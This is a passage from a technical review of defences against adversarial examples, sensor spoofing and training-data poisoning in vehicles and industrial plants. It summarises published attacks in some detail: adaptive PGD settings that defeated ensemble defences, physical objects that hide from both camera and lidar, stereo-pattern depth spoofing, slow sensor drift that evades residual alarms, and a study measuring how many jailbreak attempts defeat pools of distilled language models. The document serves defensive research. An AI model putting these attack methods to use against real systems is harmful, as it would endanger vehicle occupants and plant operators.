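H is the entropy of the average prediction, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. This term keeps some probability on the wrong labels, so that the members can differ in how they spread it. ED measures this disagreement as the squared volume spanned by the members' vectors of wrong-label probabilities, each scaled to length 1. It is 1 if the vectors are all at right angles and 0 if two of them are the same. Pang and colleagues reported that, with three networks on CIFAR-10, ADP raised accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 from 23.4% to 48.4%.

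Kariyappa and Qureshi work on the gradients directly. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

GAL = log Σ exp( cos(∇J_a, ∇J_b) ), summed over all pairs of members a and b

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so a low GAL means that few changes harm several members at once. GAL training is designed for an attacker who knows the training data and the network design but not the weights. Under one transfer attack at ε = 0.03, it raised the accuracy of five networks from 10.2% to 50.0%. At ε = 0.09, accuracy with GAL training was only 11.7%. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 88.9% to 84.0%.

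DVERGE looks for the faint patterns themselves. The program takes two unrelated pictures, say a ship and a dog, and alters the ship slightly until one of the layers inside network A responds to it almost as it does to the dog. People still see a ship, so the alteration consists of patterns that A wrongly associates with dogs. The program then trains the other networks to label the altered picture "ship", and each network takes its turn as A. In symbols, network i minimises

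E Σ_{j≠i} L_i( x′_j(x, x_s), y_s )

where x_s is the ship, y_s its label, x the dog, and x′_j the ship altered to mislead network j. E stands for the average over many pairs of pictures, and L_i is the loss of network i.

In a group of three DVERGE networks, only 3–6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one network also fooled another. With ADP, 60–70% transferred, and between two of the three GAL networks more than 80% did. DVERGE's result depends on the settings. When Yang and colleagues trained five networks with a larger ε, 79% of the examples made for one network in a particular pair fooled the other. Training three DVERGE networks also took 10.5 hours on one graphics processor, versus one hour for ordinary training.

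### Attackers who know about the combination

A low transfer rate between members shows that an example made for one network rarely fools another, but it gives little information about examples made to fool all of them. He, Wei and colleagues examined this problem in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), before any of the three training methods existed. They measured how much more an informed attacker had to change a picture to defeat a combination of weak defences than to defeat its parts. The size of a change was its length, calculated over all the pixels.

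The first combination, feature squeezing, runs one classifier on the original picture, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. The attack succeeded on every picture, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. For the digits, it needed a change of 4.76 on average, 23% more than against colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it needed less, 0.60 instead of 0.95, probably because the search against colour reduction alone had not found the smallest change that works.

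A second defence combined one general classifier with many specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. Getting all the relevant classifiers to agree confidently on a wrong answer took 6% more change to the picture than fooling a single classifier. The third defence combined three detectors of adversarial examples that different research groups had designed independently, and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it. This increased the necessary change by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, but He and colleagues still describe a change of that size as imperceptible. They suspect that transferability is one reason the combination did not help more. Examples made to evade one detector also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair.

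These increases fit the rough calculation above, in which even ideal diversity among three models only doubles the change an attacker must make. The gains are real, but an attacker who can make a slightly larger change cancels them.

Three years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen defences that had passed review at leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but these were too weak. Three of the thirteen defences were ensembles, including ADP.

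ADP needed no clever trick. The original tests had used ten steps of size ε/10, so a pixel could reach the limit only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one stage at a time at ε = 0.01:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy of the ADP ensemble |
|---|---|
| Original PGD settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
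| A different, newer attack on the remaining pictures | 0% |

The second ensemble used error-correcting codes. Each network assigns the picture to one of two groups, and the combined answers identify the class even if a few are wrong. Its reported accuracy was 57% at ε = 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues removed some calculations that made the gradients unreliable, tried several target labels for each picture, and reduced accuracy to 5%. The third, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Averaging the networks' probabilities and running 100 steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

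An ensemble's reported accuracy is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless somebody has seriously tried to attack the whole combination. These results do not prove that every ensemble must fail, and Tramèr and colleagues explicitly leave open that some versions of these techniques could improve robustness.

### What diversity is worth against different attackers

Yang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they tested the same ensembles against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. These are their accuracies for eight networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03:

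| Training method | No attack | Attacker uses ordinary ensembles | Attacker trains ensembles with the same defence | Attacker has the exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | not tested | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | not tested | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | not tested | 40.8% |

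*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests ADP because attacks prepared on a substitute model should fail if ADP really reduces transfer. ADP does badly here by that standard. Its slightly higher score against the strongest attacker is also a warning sign, since more knowledge should never make an attack weaker. Yang and colleagues suspect that ADP makes gradients hard to use but does not remove the weakness.

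DVERGE offers substantial protection against an attacker who has no access to the system and does not know how the manufacturer trained it. Half of that protection disappears once the attacker trains similar ensembles, and most of it once the attacker has the weights. Adversarial training, which teaches each network to classify altered pictures correctly, protects much better against an attacker who has the weights, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 15 percentage points. Adding DVERGE to it recovers some of that accuracy and slightly improves protection against attacks transferred from other models, but weakens protection against an attacker who has the weights.

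Diversity is therefore most useful where the models' weights are likely to stay secret, which might be true of a controller inside a guarded plant but is probably not true of a car sold to the public.

### Would many weak defences do better?

*ATHENA* (2020) argues, against He and colleagues, that a large and diverse set of weak defences can be effective together even if each one is easy to defeat. The researchers tested random ensembles of 2 to 14 defences, drawn from a library of 22, against various attacks. Under one strong optimisation-based attack, the error rate of the worst ensemble fell from 50% to 26% as the ensembles grew.

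In the simple linear calculation, a larger group helps. If the harmful directions of 14 models were all at right angles to one another, the attacker would have to fool eight of them to win a majority, which would take √8, or about 2.8, times the change needed to fool one. The gain would be much smaller with ordinary networks, because their harmful directions are similar.

Yang and colleagues measured accuracy against a fully informed attacker. With the attacker's changes limited to ε = 0.01, going from three to eight ordinary networks raised accuracy from 1.1% to 2.8%, while the same step with DVERGE networks raised it from 37.4% to 56.5%. At ε = 0.03, even the DVERGE networks improved only from 2.2% to 10.7%. Adding networks helps if their weaknesses really differ and the attacker can make only very small changes. This supports ATHENA's emphasis on diversity, but some physical attacks, such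 as putting a sticker on a road sign, make larger changes.

### Models that share a teacher

Designers who buy models from different suppliers may get less diversity than they expect. Many developers now train their models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Students of the same teacher can inherit the same weaknesses even if their designs differ.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure for this. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of altered inputs that together fool a given share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models:

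SAR = (1/M) · min { |V| : the inputs in V together fool at least a share 1 − δ of the M models }

Suppose there are 20 models and the target share is 85%, or 17 models. If one altered picture fools 17 of them, SAR is 1/20, or 0.05. If every model needs its own altered picture, SAR is 17/20, or 0.85. Each model could be equally easy to fool on its own in both cases.

Finding the exact minimum number of inputs needed to fool every model is impractical for large pools. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for one input that fools as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. The number of inputs found this way is always at or above the true minimum, so a pool may be more fragile than estimated.

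The first test of the measure used classifiers of handwritten digits. A pool with different network designs and training conditions had a higher SAR than a pool whose members differed only in their random starting weights. Twenty of the diverse classifiers were then trained further on 240,000 pictures labelled by a single teacher network. Their SAR fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the drop.

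The same happened with language models, where an attack counted as successful if it made the model answer a harmful request. The researchers fine-tuned two pools on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and afterwards on those of Claude Opus 4.6. The average number of attacks needed to defeat every model in the pool fell each time:

| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
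| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Part of this decline may instead occur because fine-tuning can make each model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A model that answers the unaltered request counts as defeated without any attack. In a third pool, of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% but SAR fell by 15.0%, so weaker individual models are unlikely to explain the whole decline.

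SAR describes a whole population of models, such as the sign readers of several car makers, better than it describes a vote inside one car. To defeat a vote, the attacker needs a single input that fools a majority of the models, and such an input can exist even when the pool's SAR is moderate. A designer choosing three models for a vote should ask which data and which teacher model each supplier used. The experiments did not include any vehicle or industrial system, so the size of the effect in those systems is unknown.

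### Choosing a model at random

A system could also keep several models and pick one at random for each input, so the attacker doesn't know which will process it. Whether this beats a majority vote depends on how many models the attacker can fool. If an altered sign fools two models out of three, the vote always fails, while random selection fails two thirds of the time. If it fools only one, the vote always succeeds, while random selection fails a third of the time.

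Choosing a model at random for each picture is less attractive in a car, because the car takes many pictures of the same sign. If one of three models is fooled, the chance of at least one wrong reading in five pictures is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. If the system stores detected signs in memory, a single wrong reading may be enough for the attack to succeed.

Randomness also does little to hinder the attacker's calculations. If each model is equally likely to be chosen, the expected loss is the average of the models' losses, and the attacker can run PGD on that average with nearly the same calculation as for an attack on the vote. Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of averaging against defences that randomise the input. One such defence, mixup inference, blends each picture with random other pictures and averages the outputs. Its reported accuracy was 57%, but an attack that averaged the gradients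 over many random blends reduced this to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the underlying model without the defence.

Regularly replacing the models with newly trained ones is more promising, because an attacker who has extracted the old weights then has to rely again on attacks that transfer from other models. In Yang and colleagues' test, eight DVERGE networks kept 10.7% accuracy against an attacker with the exact weights and 32.0% against one who had trained similar networks. The difference gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a replacement could add until the attacker extracts the new weights. ADP networks did no better against the second attacker than against the first. The manufacturer would also have to train and check every new set of models before installing it.

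### Votes with a guarantee

All these results depend on how good the attack was. A certificate avoids that problem because it proves that a model's output for a given input cannot change under any alteration within ε. If two of three models are certified for the correct label on that input, no alteration within ε can change the majority vote, however much the attacker knows.

The benefit of voting depends on whether the models are certified on different pictures. Suppose each of three models is certified for the correct label on 60% of pictures. If these are the same pictures for all three, at least two models are certified on 60%. If certification is independent across models, the figure is 3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³, or about 65%. With 40% per model, independence gives only 35%, so voting by this rule is certified on fewer pictures than a single model. Most of the protection has to come from the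 individual models and from methods that certify them, such as randomised smoothing. The choice of ε also matters, because a certificate for small changes to every pixel does not cover a sticker that completely changes a few of them.

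## Do extra sensors and physical checks catch what extra models miss?

An extra sensor, such as a lidar that scans the scene with laser pulses, adds new evidence, while extra models that process the same picture only add interpretations of it.

The extra evidence is worth most when the sensors work by different physical principles, since the same fog blinds two cameras mounted side by side. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describe the three main sensors of self-driving cars:

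| Sensor | How it works | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Records light from the scene | Detail, colour and low cost | Low light; patterns designed to mislead the network |
| Lidar | Sends out laser pulses and maps the points that reflect them | Precise distances in all directions | False laser signals can add points where there is no object |
| Radar | Sends out radio waves and analyses the echo | Works in fog and rain; measures speed | Coarse resolution; false radio signals |

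A second sensor doesn't have to measure the same quantity as the first. Marzullo (1990) points out in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* that a pressure gauge can serve as a thermometer, because the gas law links pressure to temperature.

### Combining intervals

Marzullo's method for combining sensors treats each reading as an interval that should contain the true value. If at most f of the n sensors are wrong, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The algorithm returns the range from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least n − f intervals.

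Take three sensors that measure the distance to the car ahead, of which at most one is wrong. Two honest sensors report 10–12 m and 11–13 m, so the true distance is between 11 and 12 m. The result depends on what the third sensor reports:

| False reading | Result | Does the algorithm identify the false sensor? |
|---|---|---|
| 20–22 m | 11–12 m | Yes |
| 11.8–14 m | 11–13 m | No |
| 0–100 m | 10–13 m | No |

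The reading of 20–22 m overlaps neither of the others, so it lies entirely outside the result, which proves that the sensor is wrong. The reading of 11.8–14 m is more harmful. It overlaps one correct sensor's reading from 12 to 13 m, so two sensors now support those values. This doubles the width of the result, and the three readings do not show which sensor is false.

An attacker who controls one sensor out of three can make the result less precise but cannot push it outside the range the correct sensors cover, because each end of the result must lie in at least two intervals, and at least one of those comes from a correct sensor. Marzullo also proves that if fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, the result is never wider than the interval of some correct sensor. For example, if a fourth, correct sensor reports 10.5–12.5 m, the result is 10.5–12.5 m despite the false reading of 0–100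 m. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) simulated ten sensors and found that Marzullo's algorithm performed well as long as no more than a third were faulty. If half or more are faulty, they can make the result arbitrarily wide.

The controller also needs a rule for acting on an interval. In Marzullo's chemical reactor examples, a relief valve should open if any pressure in the interval is too high, but the controller should add a catalyst only if every pressure in the interval is high enough. By the same reasoning, a car should brake according to the shortest distance in the interval. False sensors can then make it brake too early but not too late, as long as no more than f sensors are false.

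In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used a computer-checked proof to confirm that the result always contains the true value under this condition. He also discusses a practical defect, which is that a small change in one reading can change the result abruptly. If the false sensor reports 13.1–15 m, the result is 11–12 m, but if it reports 13.0–15 m, the result jumps to 11–13 m. Such a jump could pass through the controller and jolt the actuators. Schmid and Schossmaier's later rule avoids it by taking the (f + 1)th largest lower end and the (f + 1)th smallest upper end, which gives 11–13 m in both cases. However, the rule gives a wider interval when the false reading is so far off that Marzullo's algorithm would have ignored it.

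### How many false sensors can a system tolerate?

Interval fusion looks at one moment and one quantity. But a machine moves according to physical laws, so its readings at different times constrain each other, even when the sensors measure different things. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, calculated how many false sensors such a system can tolerate. They describe it by two equations:

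x(t+1) = A·x(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and A describes how the state changes from one step to the next. The vector y holds the sensor readings, and C describes what the readings would be in each state without an attack. The attacker's change to the readings is e, which is zero for every sensor the attacker doesn't control and can be any number for the others.

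The system can tolerate q attacked sensors exactly when it could still recover the state after losing any 2q sensors. The factor of two comes from ambiguity. Suppose two states, a and b, produce different readings on only 2q sensors. If the true state is a, an attacker can falsify half of these sensors to match b. If the true state is b, an attacker can falsify the other half to match a. The readings are identical in both cases, so no calculation can tell the states apart. In symbols, the condition is

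| supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z) | > 2q for every z ≠ 0

where z is the difference between two possible states, T is the number of time steps, and supp lists the sensors whose readings differ.

A train with three position sensors and two speed sensors can tolerate an attack on one sensor, because it still has at least one position sensor after losing any two sensors. One position sensor is enough to recover both its position and speed, since two successive positions give the speed. Speed sensors alone can't be used to work out where the train started. The train cannot tolerate attacks on two sensors, because an attacker who shifts two position sensors by the same 50 metres creates a false majority that fits the speed readings.

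Fawzi and colleagues prove that the number of tolerable attacks is always less than half the number of sensors, and that for almost all choices of A and C it is the largest whole number below half. For five sensors that would be two, but the train tolerates only one because its speed sensors provide no evidence about position. The number of sensors can therefore overstate how many attacks a system tolerates. Likewise, three neural networks that process the same camera picture count as only one sensor. With two sensors, no attacks are tolerable, so a car with one camera and one lidar needs some further reason to believe one over the other.

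This result assumes that the physics is linear and known exactly, and it ignores ordinary measurement noise. It also assumes that the attacker keeps to the same set of sensors throughout, which Fawzi and colleagues consider realistic if taking over a sensor takes much longer than the calculation. The false values, however, can be of any size and follow any pattern.

Computation is another obstacle. The best possible method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that could explain the readings, but this search is impractical for large systems. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that is guaranteed to work only under a stricter condition. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) covers the simpler case where N sensors measure the same quantity. It averages every group of N − q sensors and uses the group whose members lie closest to their average.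 From readings of 11.5, 12 and 21 m, it would pick the first two. Every group contains at least one honest sensor, so a false reading is used only if it is close to an honest one.

### Checking readings against physics

A physical model can also supply evidence without any extra hardware. In analytical redundancy, the computer predicts the next reading from the laws of the process and compares it with the actual one. The difference is called the residual. Small residuals are normal because sensors are noisy, so a common method adds up only the part that exceeds an allowance b:

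S(t) = max( 0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b ), with an alarm when S(t) > τ

Here r is the residual, S the running total and τ the alarm threshold.

Suppose a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead ten times per second. The last reading was 12 m and the gap is closing at 2 m/s, so the next reading should be 11.8 m. If b is 0.1 m and τ is 0.5 m, a false reading of 21 m sets off the alarm immediately. A residual of 0.2 m in every cycle sets it off at the sixth reading, because each cycle adds 0.1 m to the total after b is subtracted.

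An attacker who knows b can keep every residual at 0.1 m, so the total never rises. If the computer starts each prediction from the last reported distance, these errors accumulate, and the reported distance is wrong by 5 m after five seconds. A smaller allowance would slow the attacker down but cause more false alarms. Basing the prediction on a source the attacker doesn't control helps more. How much a slow drift matters also depends on the process. A collision can happen within five seconds, but a large water tank fills slowly enough for a person to check it.

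### A water tank with a learned twin

Physical checks can also catch errors that a model has learned. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) protects an industrial plant by frequently changing its network addresses to make the controllers harder for an intruder to find. A badly timed change could disturb the plant, so a neural network called a "digital twin" forecasts the physical effect of each change. The plant regularly retrains the twin on stored sensor records. An intruder who can poison up to 10% of those records can train it to approve dangerous changes.

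A second twin trained on the same records could learn the same lie. BALLAST instead checks the twin against a fixed equation for the water in a tank:

r = | rate of change of volume − inflow + outflow |

With the inlet open and the pump running, the tank should gain 2.5 m³ per hour and lose 1.8 m³, so its volume should rise by 0.7 m³ per hour. The check allows the measured rate to differ from this by up to 0.35 m³ per hour. If the difference exceeds that limit while the twin agrees with the sensors, somebody has probably falsified the sensor data and the twin has incorporated it. If the difference is within the limit but the twin suddenly departs from the sensors, the twin is probably wrong. Either finding alerts an operator. In other designs, an alarm switches control to a simpler controller.

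Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues tested this in an emulation of SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. They counted an attack as successful if the poisoned twin approved an action that took the plant outside its safe limits. The two rules together reduced the success rate from 78.5% to 12.1%. This is a large reduction, but the exact figures deserve some caution because the paper gives 100 trials per attack, which would normally produce whole percentages.

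The trials did not include an attacker who changes the sensor readings and command records together so that the water balance still holds. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues explicitly exclude this attacker because the attack would require access to both the stored data and the control logic. A false rate of 0.35 m³ per hour, half of the tank's normal net gain, would also stay below the detection threshold, yet it would add up to 8.4 m³ in a day. They suggest comparing the tank's level gauge with a level calculated from the accumulated flow, which would expose such a drift as long as the flow meter readings are not falsified.

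### One object that misleads camera and lidar

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors. In late fusion, a separate model processes each sensor's data, and the system combines the models' results. In early fusion, the system combines the raw data or the networks' intermediate results, and one model draws the conclusion. Researchers long regarded both as defences because they assumed that an attacker could not deceive all the sensors at once.

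*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) disproved this assumption for two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. Changing an object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points, whereas a sticker changes only its colour and hardly affects lidar. Cao and colleagues used a computer to reshape ordinary roadside objects, such as a traffic cone, until the fused system no longer detected them. To a person, the reshaped cone looks slightly worn or broken.

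They tested three types of object in 100 recorded driving scenes each, and the systems missed the altered objects more than 90% of the time. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The physical tests were more limited. A lidar mounted on a real vehicle missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. The test with both camera and lidar used a miniature scene, where both sensors missed the object at 85–90% of the positions.

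The attack requires full knowledge of the fusion software, though objects designed for one system also worked on another about 75% of the time. A separate emergency brake with radar or ultrasonic sensors might still prevent a crash. Cao and colleagues doubt this is enough, citing a study in which such brakes in popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes. Khan and colleagues describe later work on objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar at once. Using different sensors therefore makes an attack harder to prepare, but a single physical object can still make several of them fail at once.

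### When one false sensor is enough

An attacker may not need to deceive both sensors. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) altered the camera images but not the lidar data. They tested six early-fusion models and, for comparison, the camera-only model BEVFormer. In one attack, a printed pattern on the road was meant to hide everything near it, and in the other, the pattern was attached to the object it was meant to hide. The results give mAP for the whole scene and a detection score, which is the model's confidence that the target object is there.

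| Model | mAP, normal road | mAP, pattern on road | Target's score, no pattern | Target's score, pattern on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
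| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

Patterns on the target worked against every model. On average, they cut the score of the six fusion models from 0.728 to 0.156, even though the lidar still recorded the object correctly. This happened because an early-fusion model mixes features from both sensors inside one network rather than taking a vote, so false features from the camera can corrupt the result. The pattern on the road harmed only the two BEVFusion models, whose output depended on the whole picture. The other four relied mainly on the parts that showed objects.

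Cheng and colleagues also photographed three pedestrians with a printed pattern, and the average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. They combined these photographs with lidar data from an existing recording of a similar scene, so this was not a full test of a moving car. The results also do not cover late fusion, where a lidar detector could still report the object by itself. Whether the car then brakes depends on the voting rule. The affirmative rule, which keeps every reported object, would preserve the lidar's detection, but it would also let an attacker stop the car by creating a false object in either sensor's data.

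Khan and colleagues found only a few studies of attacks on sensor fusion among the 48 they reviewed, so the known attacks probably understate the problem. In their own simulation, false infrared and lidar signals together made the system detect objects that did not exist. They conclude that the fusion software has become a new point of failure, because an attacker can target the rules it uses to settle disagreements between sensors.

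### Two cameras that act as one sensor

A stereo camera has two lenses but does not provide two independent measurements of distance. It finds the same point in the left and right images and calculates the distance from the shift between them:

distance = F · B / d

F is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing between the lenses, and d is the shift in pixels. With F = 1,000 and lenses 12 cm apart, a shift of 12 pixels means a distance of 10 m, and a shift of 6 pixels means 20 m. The calculation needs both images, so they give only one distance measurement, and a false match between them makes it wrong.

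Regular patterns make false matches likely because one stripe looks like the next. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this with simple patterns and no machine learning. The attack made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than they were to a commercial camera, the ZED2. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework, and in simulation the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. The tests also covered two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar.

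The earlier *DepthVanish* (2025) used printed patterns designed by optimisation to make a board look farther away to several stereo-vision neural networks, though the errors were smaller in physical tests than in digital ones. The newer result is more worrying because its patterns are so simple. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) explains that they can also occur by accident, for example on a striped fence.

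Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and developed their own, which measures how similar the competing matches are. If several are almost equally good, the software treats the distance as doubtful and suppresses the false value. This deals with the cause of the error and does not require examples of every possible pattern.

A physical check could also help by flagging implausible speeds. If an obstacle appears to jump 12 m closer between two pictures taken a thirtieth of a second apart, it would have to be approaching at 360 metres per second. But such a check would miss a false distance that changes gradually or is present from the moment the obstacle comes into view. The car also can't dismiss everything that appears suddenly, because a child may step out from behind a parked van. An independent distance reading from radar would be more useful here than a stricter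 limit on movement.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor?

Car makers disagree about whether the extra sensors are worth having. Weißenberg (2026) reports in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other manufacturers combine several types of sensor. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues say Tesla left out lidar and radar deliberately, and call this the best example of a wider move towards vision-only systems.

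One argument for using only cameras is that they are much cheaper than lidar. They also provide the detail needed to read signs and recognise pedestrians. A camera-only car has no conflicts between different kinds of sensor to resolve, and it does not need the precise alignment and extra computation that early fusion requires. Supporters often add that people drive by sight and that roads are designed for human drivers.

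The argument for using several sensors is that they have different weaknesses. Lidar measures distance directly, while a camera has to infer it, and radar keeps working in fog. A single printed pattern can leave a camera-only car with no correct evidence. A car that combines camera and lidar data would still have correct lidar data, though it may fail to use them.

Cheng and colleagues' measurements provide some support for each side. Without an attack, all six fusion models detected objects much better than the camera-only model, BEVFormer. When the pattern was on the target, BEVFormer lost 90% of its score and the fusion models lost 79% on average. But the pattern on the road did not affect BEVFormer, which scored 0.514, and it lowered the score of one fusion model, BEVFusion-PKU, to 0.353. A badly designed fusion model can therefore do worse under attack than a system with fewer sensors.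 BEVFormer is a research model, so these figures do not measure how Tesla's cars perform.

On this evidence, using several kinds of sensor is better for detecting objects in ordinary driving. It also protects better against an attacker, but only if the design lets a correct reading override a false one. When a camera and a lidar disagree, the car can brake as a precaution, though some of these stops will be needless. A third independent source, such as radar, can often resolve the disagreement, provided that the attack has affected only one of the three. Weißenberg reports that cars still fail to recognise unusual scenes reliably, even without an attacker, whether they use one kind of sensor or several.

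## Can training be organised so that a few bad records or participants cannot change the result?

Extra models and sensors protect a machine in use, but they cannot repair a model trained on falsified records. A car maker that collects pictures of road signs from thousands of drivers cannot check every picture by hand.

### Filtering the data first

The obvious precaution is to remove suspicious records before training. A filter can compare each picture with those most similar to it. If a sign labelled "80" looks most like signs labelled "50", the label is probably wrong.

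This catches careless mistakes better than deliberate poisoning. If an attacker plants a backdoor by adding pictures of signs that carry a yellow square, each picture's closest matches may be other poisoned pictures with the same label, in which case the filter finds nothing wrong. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, point out that filters often rely on rules of thumb and have failed against adaptive attacks. Some developers instead train a detector on examples of known attacks, but Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, warn that it may not recognise new ones. Filtering can reduce the number of bad records, but the training method has to limit the damage from those that remain.

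### One model for each part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a method that lets each record influence only one of many models. A fixed rule, called a hash function, turns each record into a whole number, which for pictures is the sum of the pixel values. Levine and Feizi divide this number by k, and the remainder determines which of k parts the record goes to. They train one model on each part, and all k models vote on every new input.

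The hash function must depend only on the record itself. If developers assigned records to parts in rotation, one inserted record would push all later ones into different parts and could change every model. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records within each part and fix the random numbers that training uses. They also corrected existing code that adjusted the brightness of pictures using averages over the whole training set, because a single record could have affected every model through those averages. A filter that compares records across the whole collection would cause the same problem, so filters must work within each part separately.

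Adding or removing one record changes one part, and so at most one model. In the worst case, this model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result cannot change as long as the attacker adds or removes at most

ρ = ⌊ (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2 ⌋

records. The brackets mean rounding down. In a tie, the answer that comes first in a fixed list wins, so t is 1 if the runner-up comes before the winner in that list and 0 otherwise.

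Suppose 34 of 50 models vote for "80", 12 for "50" and four for other limits. Eleven inserted records can at worst make the vote between "80" and "50" 23 to 23. A tie goes to whichever of the two is listed first, so the certificate is 11 if that is "80" and 10 if it is "50". Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes one record and inserts another, possibly in a different part. A certificate of 11 therefore covers only five altered records.

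The formula holds whatever the bad records contain. An attacker can choose pixel values that steer a record into a particular part of the training data, but the formula already covers the worst case, in which every bad record reaches a different model and changes that model's vote in the most harmful way.

Developers can use the certificate without a clean copy of the data. If the models they trained on possibly poisoned data vote 34 to 12 for "80", and ties also favour "80", removing any 11 records would not change the answer. So if the attacker inserted no more than 11 records, clean data would have given the same answer. The guarantee also holds for a sign with a yellow square on it, so the method is useful against backdoors. But the answer from clean data can still be wrong, and the certificate does not cover an attacker who alters the sign to mislead models trained on clean data.

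### Guarantees, accuracy and cost

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of records that could be added or removed without changing the result for at least half of the test pictures. A picture counts only if the vote also classified it correctly.

| Training data | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
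|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 German signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 German signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Twenty signs are 0.05% of the training set. Splitting the data into more parts raises the highest possible certificate, which is k/2 for k parts, but leaves each model with less to learn from. With 100 parts, each model learns 43 kinds of sign from about 390 pictures, roughly nine per kind. Most of the models then misread most signs, and the label with the most votes rarely has a large lead.

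Accuracy falls considerably even with 50 parts. In Gao, Wen and Machida's experiments, the best network trained on the German signs classified 98.2% of them correctly, nine percentage points more than this vote. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' ordinary ensembles scored about 94%, compared with 70.2% here. The network designs differed, so partitioning may not explain the whole gap.

Training the 50 sign readers took only a little over two hours in total, at 2.6 minutes each on one graphics processor. The computing burden is greater in use, because all 50 have to process every picture. If each needs 15 milliseconds, running them one after another takes 750 milliseconds, which is acceptable for speed-limit recognition but too slow for steering.

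### Trustworthy pictures with doubtful labels

Sometimes only the labels are in doubt, for example when a car maker takes the pictures itself and pays another company to label them. For this case, Levine and Feizi first train a network to learn general visual features from all the pictures, without using any labels. Each of the k models then builds on these features but uses only the labels in its own part of the data, so a false label still affects only one model.

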